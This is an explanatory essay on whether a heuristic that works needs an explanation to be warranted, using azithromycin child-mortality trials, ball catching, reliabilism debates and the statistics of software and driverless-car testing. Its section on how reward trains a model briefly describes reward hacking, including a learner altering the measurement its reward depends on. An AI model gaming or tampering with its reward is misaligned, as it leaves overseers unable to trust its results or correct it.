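# Whether a learned heuristic needs an explanation to be warranted, or whether its results are enough

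## The question and its terms

A learned heuristic is a rule or tendency that a person or system acquired because it worked on past cases, not because anyone derived it from known principles. Doctors, athletes and machine-learning models depend on such heuristics, often when nobody can explain why they work. Philosophers of knowledge, medical researchers and people who train AI systems have each had to ask whether good results are enough to make a heuristic reasonable to depend on, or whether someone must also have an explanation.

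A child-health programme in West Africa illustrates the question. For years, health workers in parts of Africa gave the antibiotic azithromycin to whole communities to control trachoma, an eye disease. Investigators saw signs that it also helped against malaria, diarrhoea and pneumonia, and two studies in Ethiopia suggested that it reduced child deaths. Keenan, Bailey and colleagues (2018) tested this directly in *Mass azithromycin distribution for reducing childhood mortality in sub-Saharan Africa*, randomly assigning 1,533 communities in Malawi, Niger and Tanzania to azithromycin or a placebo. Every six months they offered a dose to all children aged 1 to 59 months, sick or healthy. Over two years, mortality was 13.5% lower in the communities given the drug (95% confidence interval 6.7% to 19.8%). The trial did not investigate how the drug prevented deaths, and *Mass azithromycin distribution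 and nutritional status among children aged 1–59 months*, a later analysis, still calls the mechanisms "incompletely understood".

Niger, Nigeria, Burkina Faso and Mali now run large programmes on this basis, according to *Mass azithromycin distribution and antibiotic resistance in the gut and nasopharynx*. Are they entitled to do so? More generally, if an action reliably gives good results but it is very hard to find out why, may one rely on it? And if a learner, human or machine, proposes such an action, should its trainers reward it? Wei Dai and Paul Christiano, who write about AI safety, argued over these questions in roughly this form.

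### Terms

Suppose a driver tries several roads to work and settles on a back road because she tends to arrive sooner. Her habit is a learned heuristic. Her arrival times are *outcome evidence*, the record of results from using or testing a heuristic. A *causal explanation* is an account of what in the world makes the heuristic work, and so of when it would stop working. Perhaps a school on the main road draws heavy traffic at half past eight, so the back road should lose its advantage in the holidays. That change would be a *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases in which someone learned or tested a heuristic and the cases in which they use it.

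If a colleague asks why she took the back road, the driver may answer that it is shorter. That is a *verbal explanation*, a reason put into words, whether or not it describes what produced the decision. Her answer could be wrong because the road isn't shorter, or because distance played no part in her choice. A *faithful explanation* correctly describes what the person or model used to make the decision.

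*Warrant* is what makes it reasonable to rely on a heuristic or believe its output, apart from the fact that it happens to be right. Someone who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the correct time has a true belief but no warrant for it. The dispute is over whether warrant can come only from evidence of outcomes, or also from a causal explanation, a stated reason, or an inspection of the system that uses the heuristic.

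A system is *opaque* when people cannot follow its path from input to output, as when a bank's software rejects a credit card application without comment. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who lacks the reasons. Opacity is "shallow" when only the customer lacks them and the bank could find them, "standard" when the bank's own analysts do not know what the system does, and "deep" when no analyst could ever know. Müller also compares two definitions. For the philosopher Paul Humphreys, a process is opaque to someone who does not know everything about it that bears on whether to believe the result. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek define opacity as a person's inability to survey all the steps of the *justification*. Müller finds the second definition more useful because the rejected customer who asks "why?" wants a justification for the decision as well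 as its cause. The bank might trace every calculation that led to the rejection and still have no good reason for it.

*Interpretability* means both the study of what a trained model computes internally and the degree to which people can understand that computation. Studying a model this way is like opening a watch to see which wheels drive the hands, whereas gathering outcome evidence is like comparing the watch with a reliable clock.

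### What the warrant is for

A single output of a heuristic, the general claim that the heuristic works, and the decision to use or reward it may each need warrant. Evidence that settles whether one is warranted can leave the others open.

Some outputs of a method cannot be checked individually. If a child in one of the trial communities took her dose and is alive a year later, almost certainly nobody can tell whether the dose saved her. In the placebo communities 16.5 children died per 1,000 child-years, so a reduction of 13.5% amounts to about two deaths averted per 1,000 child-years, and nearly all the children who took the drug would have lived without it. *Rigour versus the need for evidential diversity* argues more generally that no method, randomised or otherwise, lets anyone observe a treatment's effect on one individual, and that a trial estimates an average over many. Other outputs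 need no support from the method behind them. If someone guesses two factors of a large number, multiplying them shows whether the guess is right, regardless of the guesser's history.

The general claim that azithromycin distribution lowers child mortality is well supported as an average across the three trial sites, but not for every site separately. Keenan and colleagues found a reduction of 18.1% in Niger, but only 5.7% in Malawi and 3.4% in Tanzania, and the last two estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. They also could not conclude that the drug works less well in Malawi and Tanzania, since the differences between sites could be due to chance.

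A decision to use a heuristic also depends on the possible harms and the stakes. Mass distribution of an antibiotic favours resistant bacteria, so a ministry could accept that the programme saves lives and still hesitate. The driver, however, may reasonably try the back road on one neighbour's tip, because a bad guess would delay her by only ten minutes. Müller observes that people demand much more justification when stakes are high, as in courts and safety-critical work. Rewarding a heuristic has wider effects than using it once, because reward makes a learner more likely to act in the same way again. It strengthens whatever tendency produced the action, including in situations that nobody has checked.

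### Knowing that a rule works and knowing why

A person can know that using a rule causes better results without knowing why it does. Knowing that it works and knowing why are both causal knowledge, and much of the dispute over heuristics comes from treating them as the same thing. People make this mistake when they dismiss a well-tested rule as "mere correlation" because its mechanism is unknown, or when they infer from a successful trial that they understand where else the rule will succeed.

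Observation alone often cannot establish even that a rule works. *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality* gives the example of a drug whose users may differ from non-users in some other way that affects their health, which statisticians call a confounder. Families who obtain more medicine might also have cleaner water, for instance. Randomisation deals with this by letting chance decide who gets the drug. In the azithromycin trial, a computer randomly assigned the communities, so wealth, water and access to clinics could differ between the groups only by luck. The placebo looked the same as the drug, so neither families nor field staff knew who had received which. Researchers could therefore attribute a difference in deaths too large to be luck to the drug, without knowing how azithromycin acts in the body.

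Medicine did not always accept this kind of argument. *Randomized controlled trials versus rough set analysis* recounts that people long assumed doctors should justify a therapy from biochemistry, physiology and other basic sciences. Such support is indirect and only as strong as the theories behind it, whereas a trial tests the therapy itself.

It has taken longer to find out why azithromycin works. Before the trial, experts expected any benefit to come from fewer respiratory infections, less diarrhoea and less malaria. *Biannual mass azithromycin distributions and malaria parasitemia in pre-school children in Niger* describes how the investigators kept detailed health checks out of the main trial, because the checks might have affected survival, and ran smaller parallel trials in the same areas. One hypothesis was that antibiotics help children grow, which would protect them against diseases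 linked to malnutrition. *Effect of Mass Azithromycin Distributions on Childhood Growth in Niger* reports no significant overall effect on height or weight among 2,230 children measured in 30 communities. A reduction in infectious disease looks like the better explanation. Sié, Ouattara and colleagues (2025), in *Mass Azithromycin Distribution and Cause-Specific Mortality among Children Ages 1–59 Months Old*, cite a trial in Niger in which deaths from malaria, dysentery, meningitis and pneumonia all fell. The mechanism is therefore partly understood, but it is harder to determine how much of the benefit goes directly to the child who takes the dose and how much comes from reduced transmission to everyone else.

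That gap mattered in practice. In 2020 the World Health Organization advised countries that adopted the programme to treat only infants aged 1 to 11 months, to limit resistance. Nobody had tested the narrower rule, though the existing evidence seemed to favour it. Keenan and colleagues had found the largest reduction, 24.9%, in children aged 1 to 5 months. If the drug mainly protected the child who took it, treating infants alone should have kept the benefit for infants.

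*Spillover of Azithromycin Mass Drug Administration and Child Survival* describes a later trial in Niger, AVENIR, which compared three policies: azithromycin for all children aged 1 to 59 months, azithromycin for infants with placebo for older children, and placebo for all. Treating the whole age range reduced child mortality by 14%. Treating infants alone produced no statistically significant reduction, yet infant mortality was 17% lower where older children also received the drug. In *Integration of azithromycin mass administration to 1–11-month-old children*, Yago-Wienne, Toure and colleagues (2026) also found no effect from treating only infants in Burkina Faso, with 2.6 deaths per 1,000 child-years on the drug and 2.5 on placebo. This result is weak evidence on its own, because deaths were so rare that the trial had only a 10% chance of detecting the effect the researchers were looking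 for. They suggest that older children drive transmission, so treating them protects the infants around them. Consistent with this, *Cause-Specific Mortality among Infants in a Randomized Controlled Trial of Azithromycin* mentions that mortality did not differ from placebo when clinics in Burkina Faso gave the drug to individual infants at routine visits.

One rule's sound record did not transfer to a slightly different rule. Someone with an account of transmission could have anticipated the problem, but another trial exposed it and also supplied much of the evidence for that account.

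### When the stated reason is false

A heuristic can have a causal explanation even when the people who use it can give no verbal one, as catching a ball shows. Children learn the method by watching objects fly towards them; nobody teaches it to them. Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, studied what people know about it. For balls thrown straight at the catcher, they regard it as generally agreed that people attend to the upward angle of their gaze and run so that this angle keeps rising, but ever more slowly. If the angle starts to fall, the ball will land short and the catcher must move forward faster. If its rise speeds up, the ball will go over the catcher's head.

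The geometry explains why this works. If we ignore air resistance and suppose the ball starts at eye height and will reach a stationary catcher's eye at time T, then at time t its height above the eye is (g/2)·t·(T − t) and its distance from the catcher is v·(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and v is the ball's horizontal speed. The tangent of the gaze angle is height divided by distance, or g·t/(2v). The tangent therefore grows at a steady rate, and the angle keeps rising, though more and more slowly, even after the ball passes its highest point.

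Catchers cannot report this. Reed and colleagues asked 18 people who considered themselves above average at ball games how they knew where to move. Only one, a physics student working from first principles, mentioned gaze angle, and he was wrong about how catchers use it. The others either credited "experience" or said that they judged from the highest point of the ball's flight. The second answer is false, because a catcher facing the ball sees nothing that marks the highest point, and fielders start running before the ball gets there. In another experiment, nine people caught balls while attending to their gaze and then chose a description of how it had moved. On the catch nearest eye level, only one chose correctly. In an experiment with 24 students, people were as sure of their answers about the eye-level ball, which they mostly got wrong, as of the answers they got right.

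Researchers can describe the mechanism that people use to catch a ball, but the catchers themselves cannot. They explain it fluently but inaccurately, and anyone who followed their explanation would miss the ball. Their mistaken explanation does not make them any worse at catching.

### How reward trains a model

A machine-learning model turns inputs into outputs using a very large set of adjustable numbers. In *supervised learning*, trainers show the model correct outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to bring the model's outputs closer to them. In *reinforcement learning*, the model tries something and receives a score, called the reward, instead of being shown the correct output. The algorithm then adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring actions more likely. Müller gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that was trained on whether it won the game, not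 on whether any particular move was correct. Over many rounds, tendencies that earn reward persist and others fade, which leaves a learned heuristic spread across the numbers. The programmers may have no idea what that heuristic is.

The *overseer* is the person or system that judges the learner's actions and sets its reward. *Outcome supervision* rewards only the final result, as when a teacher marks only the answer to a sum. *Process supervision* rewards the steps or the plan, based on the overseer's judgment of them, as when a teacher gives marks for the working.

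Any reward is a stand-in for what the designers want. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* describes how a designer usually writes a simple reward that seems to match the user's goals, finds that the agent scores highly through unintended behaviour, and revises the reward. Earning high reward in this way is called *reward hacking*. It makes rewarding a learner on results riskier than relying on azithromycin, because the drug has no influence on how census workers count deaths, whereas a learner whose reward depends on a measurement may learn to change the measurement. One response is to give no reward for anything the overseer cannot understand. A guest on AXRP (2025), a podcast about research on AI risk, described a training scheme that does this for long-term plans, with human feedback favouring those that people both understand and approve of.

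### The main positions

Some hold that people may rely on a heuristic that reliably succeeds, even if nobody can explain it, a view close to what philosophers call reliabilism. Others accept results only within limits, for instance only for cases like those already tested, or only where the learner cannot tamper with the measurement. A third group requires an explanation before anyone relies on a heuristic or rewards it, but they disagree about whether it must be a causal account, a stated reason or an inspection of the model. The same person can, without contradiction, give different answers depending on what is being warranted, such as accepting a drug because of its trial results but refusing to reward an AI system for a plan that nobody understands.

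## Whether reliability is enough without reasons

The American philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the best-known defence of the idea that a reliable method can justify a belief even if the believer has no reasons to offer. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) holds that whether a belief is justified, which here means much the same as warranted, depends on the process that caused it. The believer may know very little about that process, and Goldman does not share the common assumption that anyone with a justified belief can say what justifies it.

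Goldman reached this view by looking at simpler proposals that fail. On one proposal, a belief is justified whenever it could not be false. A man who accepted a difficult theorem after hopelessly confused reasoning would then have a justified belief, because true mathematical statements cannot be false. That seems wrong because of how the man came to believe the theorem. Goldman therefore compared bad ways of forming beliefs, such as wishful thinking and guesswork, which often lead to error, with good ones, such as perception and memory, which mostly lead to truth. He concluded that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. This also explains why some beliefs are better justified than others. A hiker who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards has more justification than one who glimpses it far away, because close looks mislead people less often.

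Reasoning needs a further condition, because even faultless reasoning can lead from false premises to a false conclusion. Goldman calls a process "conditionally reliable" if its conclusions are mostly true whenever the beliefs it starts from are true. A conclusion is then justified if the reasoning is conditionally reliable and the starting beliefs are also justified.

Goldman thought a process could justify beliefs without being right every time. He deliberately left open how often it must be right, and whether reliability is its actual success rate or its tendency to succeed. The two can differ. If a tipster tosses a coin to pick the winners of ten two-horse races and gets them all right, his record is perfect, but his method still tends to be right only half the time. Outcome evidence shows the record directly, but people have to infer the tendency from it.

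Memory provides an everyday example in Goldman's favour. Many people know when some historical figure was born but have forgotten where they learned it, and could say little to justify the belief if asked. Goldman thinks it can still be justified, because they originally had good evidence and memory preserved the belief.

### Reasons the believer can reach

Internalists deny that reliability is enough. They hold that whatever justifies a belief must be available to the believer, at least on reflection. In *Evidentialism* (1985), Feldman and Conee defend a view of this kind, in which justification depends on the believer's evidence. They give the example of someone who sees that the lights are on and cannot help believing it. Her belief is clearly justified. What she sees is her evidence, and she doesn't need to state an argument or have a theory of how eyes work.

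Reliabilists often reply with the example of chicken sexers, whom hatcheries employ to sort day-old chicks into males and females. As philosophers usually tell the story, an expert picks up a chick and gives the right answer almost every time, but has no idea how she does it. If she knows the chick's sex, knowledge does not require reasons.

The legend about chicken sexers is only partly true. Japanese researchers developed a method in the 1920s and 1930s in which the sorter opens the chick's vent and looks for a tiny bump, which tends to differ in shape between the sexes. Teachers tell students where to look. In 1987 the psychologists Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar interviewed a man who had sexed some 55 million chicks and turned his account into short instructions. After reading them, untrained people judged photographs about as well as a group of professionals. The skill still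 takes long practice, and experts may struggle to describe what decided a hard case. But they know what they are looking at, and they learn their success rate when others check their work. A real chicken sexer therefore has good evidence that she can trust her own judgement.

In 1980, Laurence BonJour imagined a man named Norman who is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects. Norman has no evidence for or against clairvoyance, or for or against his having it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour argues that the belief is still unjustified, because from Norman's own point of view it would be an accident if it were true.

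Keith Lehrer later described a similar case. A surgeon implants a device in Mr Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and makes him believe the reading. His temperature beliefs are always accurate, but he does not know about the device and has never checked them. Lehrer denies that Truetemp knows the temperature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Armstrong had earlier likened a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. Truetemp's beliefs are reliable in this way, but many people feel that he still lacks something knowledge requires.

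Some reliabilists accept that Norman's belief is justified and blame our reluctance to say so on the strangeness of clairvoyance. Goldman's 1979 paper suggests another answer by requiring that the believer not have another reliable process available that would have led him to give up the belief. In a 1986 book, Goldman applied a similar idea to Norman, who ought to reason that if he were clairvoyant, he would have noticed his hunches turning out right. Since he hasn't, he should distrust this hunch.

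That handles Norman's case fairly well, but it partly concedes the internalists' point, because reliability now justifies a belief only if nothing the believer could easily work out counts against it. But if internalists require everyone to have evidence that their methods are reliable, small children who have never thought about the reliability of eyesight could not justifiably believe that there is a dog in the room. Feldman and Conee can avoid this result by counting the child's visual experience as evidence. Norman has no comparable experience, because his belief simply occurs to him.

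### When Norman learns of his record

Suppose Norman starts recording his hunches about where the President is. He checks 200 of them in the next day's newspapers and finds that 190 were right. He still has no idea how he does it, but he now has a reason to believe the next hunch, because hunches like it have nearly always been correct. If the hunch is true, that will no longer be an accident from his point of view, and an internalist can agree that he is justified. He does need the newspapers, because if he checked his hunches by clairvoyance, they would probably all seem right whether or not he had the power.

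"Without reasons" can mean without evidence that a method is reliable or without an explanation of why it is, and the notebook separates the two. BonJour's example concerns a person who uses a reliable method but has no evidence that it is reliable. People deciding whether to rely on a tested drug or model have that evidence and lack only an explanation, so BonJour's objection does not apply to them. An internalist can accept a good record as a reason to rely on a method, even if nobody understands how it works.

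One person can have an ability while another has the reason to trust it. If a newspaper editor had kept the notebook without telling Norman, the editor would have good grounds for believing Norman's next report, even if Norman did not. People who use a machine-learning model are in the editor's position. Whether the model has reasons of its own does not settle whether its users have good reasons to believe its output.

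### Durán's reliability indicators

Juan Durán has developed computational reliabilism, a version of reliabilism for computers. It began with computer simulations. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) named four sources of reliability: checking and validating the simulation, testing whether its results are robust, its history of success and failure, and expert knowledge. Durán extended the theory to machine learning in a preprint (2025) and a book chapter (2026), both titled *Beyond Transparency*.

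Under the preprint's definition, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm gives true outputs most of the time, which requires its developers to have specified, coded and maintained it using various "reliability indicators". The chapter's definition has the same structure but refers to a reliable algorithmic *system*, which includes the people and practices around the program. It also counts outputs as "true" if they are scientifically valid or adequate for the purpose. In both versions Durán says that reliability is a tendency to give true outputs and not merely a track record. He contrasts this with Goldman's "frequentist" view, although Goldman's 1979 paper leaves the choice between the two open.

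Durán sorts the indicators into three types:

- *Technical performance* covers how developers collect data, choose a design, handle errors and test the program, including on unfamiliar data. For example, they might compare a program's predictions about a disease with what happened to earlier patients. Failures count too. Durán cites the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients overdoses after its makers tested the software poorly and included no backup to catch its faults.
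- *Computer-based scientific practice* covers expert knowledge and how well the program fits with established science. BenevolentAI, a system that suggested the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19, drew on research papers and on known links between genes, diseases and drugs. Expertise can also be local. IBM's Watson for Oncology did well in the United States, according to Durán, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors.
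- *The social construction of reliability* covers debate among scientists over whether to accept a result. After BenevolentAI's suggestion, a critic warned that baricitinib could weaken defences against other viruses, especially in patients with poor immunity. The researchers accepted limits on when the system's suggestion applied.

Computational reliabilism requires more than good outcomes, since the list goes well beyond success rates. Durán gives the example of a program that he considers unreliable despite its high score. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by police. The network sorted the faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal" and scored 0.954 on a standard measure. Durán takes this to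 mean that it was right about 95% of the time, but the measure actually gives the chance that the network ranks a random "criminal" photograph above a random "non-criminal" one. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%. That suggests that it had originally found some real difference between the two sets of photographs, but not that the difference had anything to do with crime.

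Durán concludes that nobody could justifiably call someone a criminal on this basis, however accurate the network was. His verdict is easier to accept than his claim that it would hold at any level of accuracy. The two sets of photographs might have differed in ways that would not hold elsewhere, and being convicted of a crime is not the same as having committed one. Either problem would let a reliabilist deny that the network reliably detects criminals. But if the network did identify criminals correctly in every relevant population, a theory that defines reliability by true outputs should presumably count its outputs as justified, even if it used no criminology.

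The difficulty is that the indicators' role is ambiguous. They might be evidence that a system tends to give true outputs, in which case a thorough enough test could make up for a lack of theory. Or they might be requirements in their own right. Durán suggests the second when he says that good technical performance and good scientific practice are each necessary but not sufficient. Yet he also considers an imaginary version of BenevolentAI that analyses data without using any medical theory. He would accept its suggestion of a drug once researchers had related it to existing knowledge and clinical trials had shown that the drug worked, so his acceptance would rest partly on outcome evidence. Durán also admits that he has no full account of how to weigh the indicators when they conflict, which is when people would most need one.

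Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, also argue against relying on transparency instead of reliability. If a second program claims to show how an opaque one works, users need a reason to trust the second program, which may be just as opaque. The argument shows that an explanation needs independent support, but not that explanations are useless, and Durán and Jongsma themselves suggest adding transparency to the indicators of reliability.

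### The argument in steps

The case for relying on a tested but unexplained heuristic can now be stated more carefully. It starts from a weaker claim than Goldman's, because it requires evidence of reliability and not just reliability:

1. A person is warranted in believing an output if she has good evidence that the heuristic is reliable for cases of that kind, and no good evidence that the output is false.
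2. A record of results can be good evidence that a heuristic is reliable for some kind of case, even if nobody can explain why it works.
3. The present case is of that kind.
4. She has no good evidence that this output is false.
5. So she is warranted in believing the output without an explanation.
6. Anyone who is warranted in believing an output is warranted in acting on it.
7. So she is warranted in acting on the output without an explanation.

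Lotteries raise a doubt about premise 1. If a lottery has a million tickets and one winner, any given ticket will almost certainly lose. Many philosophers still hesitate to say that a ticket holder is justified, before the draw, in believing outright that her ticket will lose. Evidence about a whole class may seem insufficient to justify a belief about one member of it. A defender can reply that she should be as confident as the odds suggest and need not believe outright that she will lose. That degree of confidence is usually enough for deciding what to do, as when a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know how likely the diagnosis is to be right.

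Premise 2 is only that a record *can* be good evidence. Wu and Zhang's network shows how a high score can fail to establish what it seems to, and any record is subject to statistical limits. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, ask when astronomers should trust opaque methods, which could help turn patchy radio data into pictures of black holes. They require training data that cover a wide range of physical possibilities, and they want researchers to track the biases their own choices introduce. They also want a new method to succeed first in areas astronomers have already explored by other means. Even then, they would trust machine learning only where other methods independently check its results. Under these conditions, they see little need to understand how the method works. This supports premise 2, but only where independent checks exist.

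### Which success rate applies?

Premise 3 is that the present case is of the kind that people have tested, but every case belongs to many kinds at once. Goldman noticed this problem, known as the generality problem, in 1979, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman made it a leading objection to reliabilism in 1998. Only a type of process has a success rate, and any single act of forming a belief is an example of countless types. Someone who recognises a maple tree through a window is using eyesight, using eyesight through glass, and identifying a tree in the afternoon. These types may differ in reliability, and Conee and Feldman argued that reliabilists had no principled way to say which one counts.

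Suppose a model reads medical scans and is right 95% of the time overall, but only 70% of the time in a subgroup that makes up a tenth of patients. Suppose also that the clarity of the scan matters within the subgroup. A test on 1,000 patients might turn out like this:

| Kind of case | Patients | Correct | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |
| Outside the subgroup | 900 | 880 | 98% |
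| In the subgroup | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| In the subgroup, clear scan | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| In the subgroup, blurred scan | 80 | 51 | 64% |

A doctor gets a result for a patient who is in the subgroup and has a clear scan. The model's success rate is 95% if the doctor counts her simply as a patient, 70% if he counts her as a member of the subgroup, and 95% if he also includes the clear scan. If he describes the case so fully that it fits only her, the rate is either 100% or 0%, depending on whether the model is right about her. Goldman saw that types as narrow as this last one lead to this absurd result.

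He suggested that ordinary thinking uses broad types, perhaps only those that can take beliefs about any subject as input. He wanted to exclude processes such as "believing whatever the Pope says", which would be perfectly reliable if the Pope were infallible. But judging the scan by a broad type gives the wrong level of confidence. A doctor who knows that her patient is in the subgroup, and knows nothing about the effect of clarity, should be 70% confident, rather than 95% confident because the model does well on other people.

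The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which there are good statistics. This is sensible, but deciding which statistics are good takes judgement, because 19 correct answers out of 20 is much weaker evidence than 950 out of 1,000. A doctor following Reichenbach's advice would be 95% confident if she knew only the overall rate, and 70% confident after learning about the subgroup. She might cautiously raise her confidence again after learning about the clear scan. Buijsman examines the same problem for machine-learning algorithms, because people often have unusually detailed information about how reliable these algorithms are.

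Reichenbach's advice helps the doctor more than it helps Goldman. It makes the right level of confidence depend on what she knows about the patient and the test, which is close to what Feldman and Conee say about evidence. The generality problem is therefore a more serious objection to reliabilism as a theory of justification than to the practice of relying on tested methods. It does rule out the common habit of quoting a model's overall accuracy as if it applied to every output.

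Sometimes nobody knows that a difference between cases matters until the method fails. Doboszewski and Elder describe a model that learned to estimate how much matter a simulated universe contains from the properties of a single galaxy, with an accuracy of up to 10%. The model failed when researchers gave it galaxies from a different set of simulations. Until then, "simulated galaxies" had looked like the relevant kind of case. Because the model is opaque, its users could not easily find out what had gone wrong, but they did discover the failure by testing the model on the other simulations.

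### When an expert disagrees

Premise 4 fails when someone has good reason to think the output is wrong. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, considers a specialist who recommends one treatment while an opaque system recommends another. She cannot ask the system to defend its recommendation, as she could ask a colleague. A computational reliabilist might tell her to follow whichever is more reliable, but Hatherley objects that people often do not know which that is. The system might do better across the whole population, and the specialist better in the local community or for patients with a certain disease. He sees no obvious reason to prefer one of these comparisons, and notes that claims that machines outperform experts have often proved exaggerated.

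This is the generality problem again, but with two success rates to compare. It shows that doctors often lack the evidence the argument requires, but not that this evidence would be insufficient if they had it. Hatherley grants that computational reliabilism works where one side is demonstrably more reliable.

Some of the missing evidence could come from the disagreements. Suppose a doctor and a system each give yes-or-no diagnoses for 1,000 patients. Both are right about 850 and both are wrong about 30. Only the system is right about 70, and only the doctor is right about 50. The system is then right 92% of the time and the doctor 90%, but the system is right about only 58% of the 120 patients on whom they disagree. A doctor who disagrees with the system should therefore not give its answer 92% confidence. With no other information, she has a slight reason to follow it. If she has information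 the system lacked, such as the patient's allergy to the drug it recommends, she may have a much stronger reason not to follow it.

### From belief to action

The weakest premise in the argument is premise 6, that anyone warranted in believing an output is warranted in acting on it. Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, are sympathetic to reliabilism about belief. They compare a trained network with an expert bird-watcher who recognises a rare bird but cannot say exactly how. A novice might guess the bird correctly, but only the expert is justified. They infer that it is probably a mistake to demand explanations on the grounds that nobody could believe an opaque model without them.

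Smart and colleagues think that decisions about people's lives also need moral justification. Their main example is COMPAS, a program that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, which American courts have used in deciding whether to release them. They argue that someone affected by such a decision must be able to contest it, and that some person must be answerable for it. A prisoner cannot present mitigating circumstances to the program, however accurate its scores are.

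The objection shows that a warranted belief is not enough to justify acting on it, but it does not show that an explanation of the model is what's missing. A prisoner could challenge his score without anyone knowing how the program computes it, by showing that the court had the wrong criminal record or that the program does badly for people like him. A judge could hear his appeal and take responsibility for the result. Smart and colleagues recommend a similar "wrapper" of human procedures around the machine's output. Whether institutions also owe the prisoner reasons is a separate question.

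Reliabilists can accept all this. Durán and Jongsma say that a justified belief is necessary but not sufficient for a doctor to act. In their example, an algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately. Others would wait for symptoms, because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups could believe the algorithm and say they were putting safety first. They disagree about which risk to take with the baby, which the algorithm's success rate cannot settle.

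## What a record of success can show

How strongly a record of results supports a heuristic depends on which cases the record covers and how people chose them. Suppose a program has trained on 1,000 X-rays labelled with the correct diagnoses, and now diagnoses all 1,000 correctly. It may have learned what a fracture looks like, or it may have stored the answers. Developers therefore test the program on X-rays they kept out of its training. A program that had only stored answers would do no better than guessing on these.

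The test cases must also resemble the cases people will use the program on, and the safest way to ensure this is to draw the test cases at random from that group. A hospital can do so even after it starts using the program, by asking a radiologist to recheck a random sample of each week's diagnoses. The unchecked diagnoses then differ from the checked ones only by chance, and the hospital can calculate how large that difference could be. If the hospital begins to scan a different group of patients (a distribution shift), it needs a new sample.

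### The rule of three

Suppose the radiologist finds no mistakes in *n* randomly chosen diagnoses. The program might still fail in some fraction *p* of all cases. If the cases are independent, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when *p* is small. This chance falls to about 5% when pn is 3. So after *n* correct diagnoses without a mistake, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 correct diagnoses, the bound is about 1%. One mistake among the 300 would raise it to about 1.6%.

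A bound of 1% means that if the failure rate were 1% or more, a run of 300 correct answers would happen at most 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, because that probability also depends on what the radiologist had reason to think before the test.

The calculation requires no knowledge of how the program works, and a few hundred cases are enough for many everyday uses. But halving the bound takes twice as many cases, so the rule requires a great many when failures must be very rare.

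### Disasters too rare to test for

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered software that controls aircraft and nuclear reactors. Engineers have traditionally wanted such systems to have at most a one-in-ten-million to one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a mission of one to ten hours. Software that met the stricter figure over ten hours would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait for one failure would be 114 years, and Butler and Finelli note that the cost rarely allows more than ten. By the rule of three, 95% confidence that the software met this figure would take about 30 billion hours of running without a failure.

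Programmers cannot avoid lengthy testing by extrapolating from their progress in removing bugs. Butler and Finelli tried such an extrapolation with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed bugs. A curve fitted to these figures predicts that the program would be safe enough for a flight-control system after 23 bugs were removed. Even if the trend continued perfectly, failures would by then be so rare that finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

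Slow systems are an exception. If a program receives one input a day, about 420 million tests would match the strict requirement. At a tenth of a second per test, this would take 1.3 years, but engineers would also need a quick way to tell whether each answer was right. Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) likewise argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* concludes that the levels people can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". Aircraft software could still be as safe as its makers hope, even if nobody could learn this from its record.

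Driverless cars raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. According to RAND, an American research institute, Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so deaths are numerous but rare per mile. The rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that RAND's researchers calculated that cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 275 million is 1.09 per 100 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. RAND's own report, *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), concludes that developers also need other ways to test safety.

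Showing that driverless cars are somewhat safer than human drivers takes far more miles than ruling out that they are more dangerous. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's figure of 5 billion miles for an improvement of 20%. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the safer cars about 43, a gap that luck could easily produce over a shorter distance. The paper objects that RAND used a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. That objection does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from an exact calculation. Driverless Future, a blog, objects that RAND should have counted fatal crashes rather than deaths, because one crash can kill several people. Its corrected figure is 291 million miles, only slightly more than 275 million.

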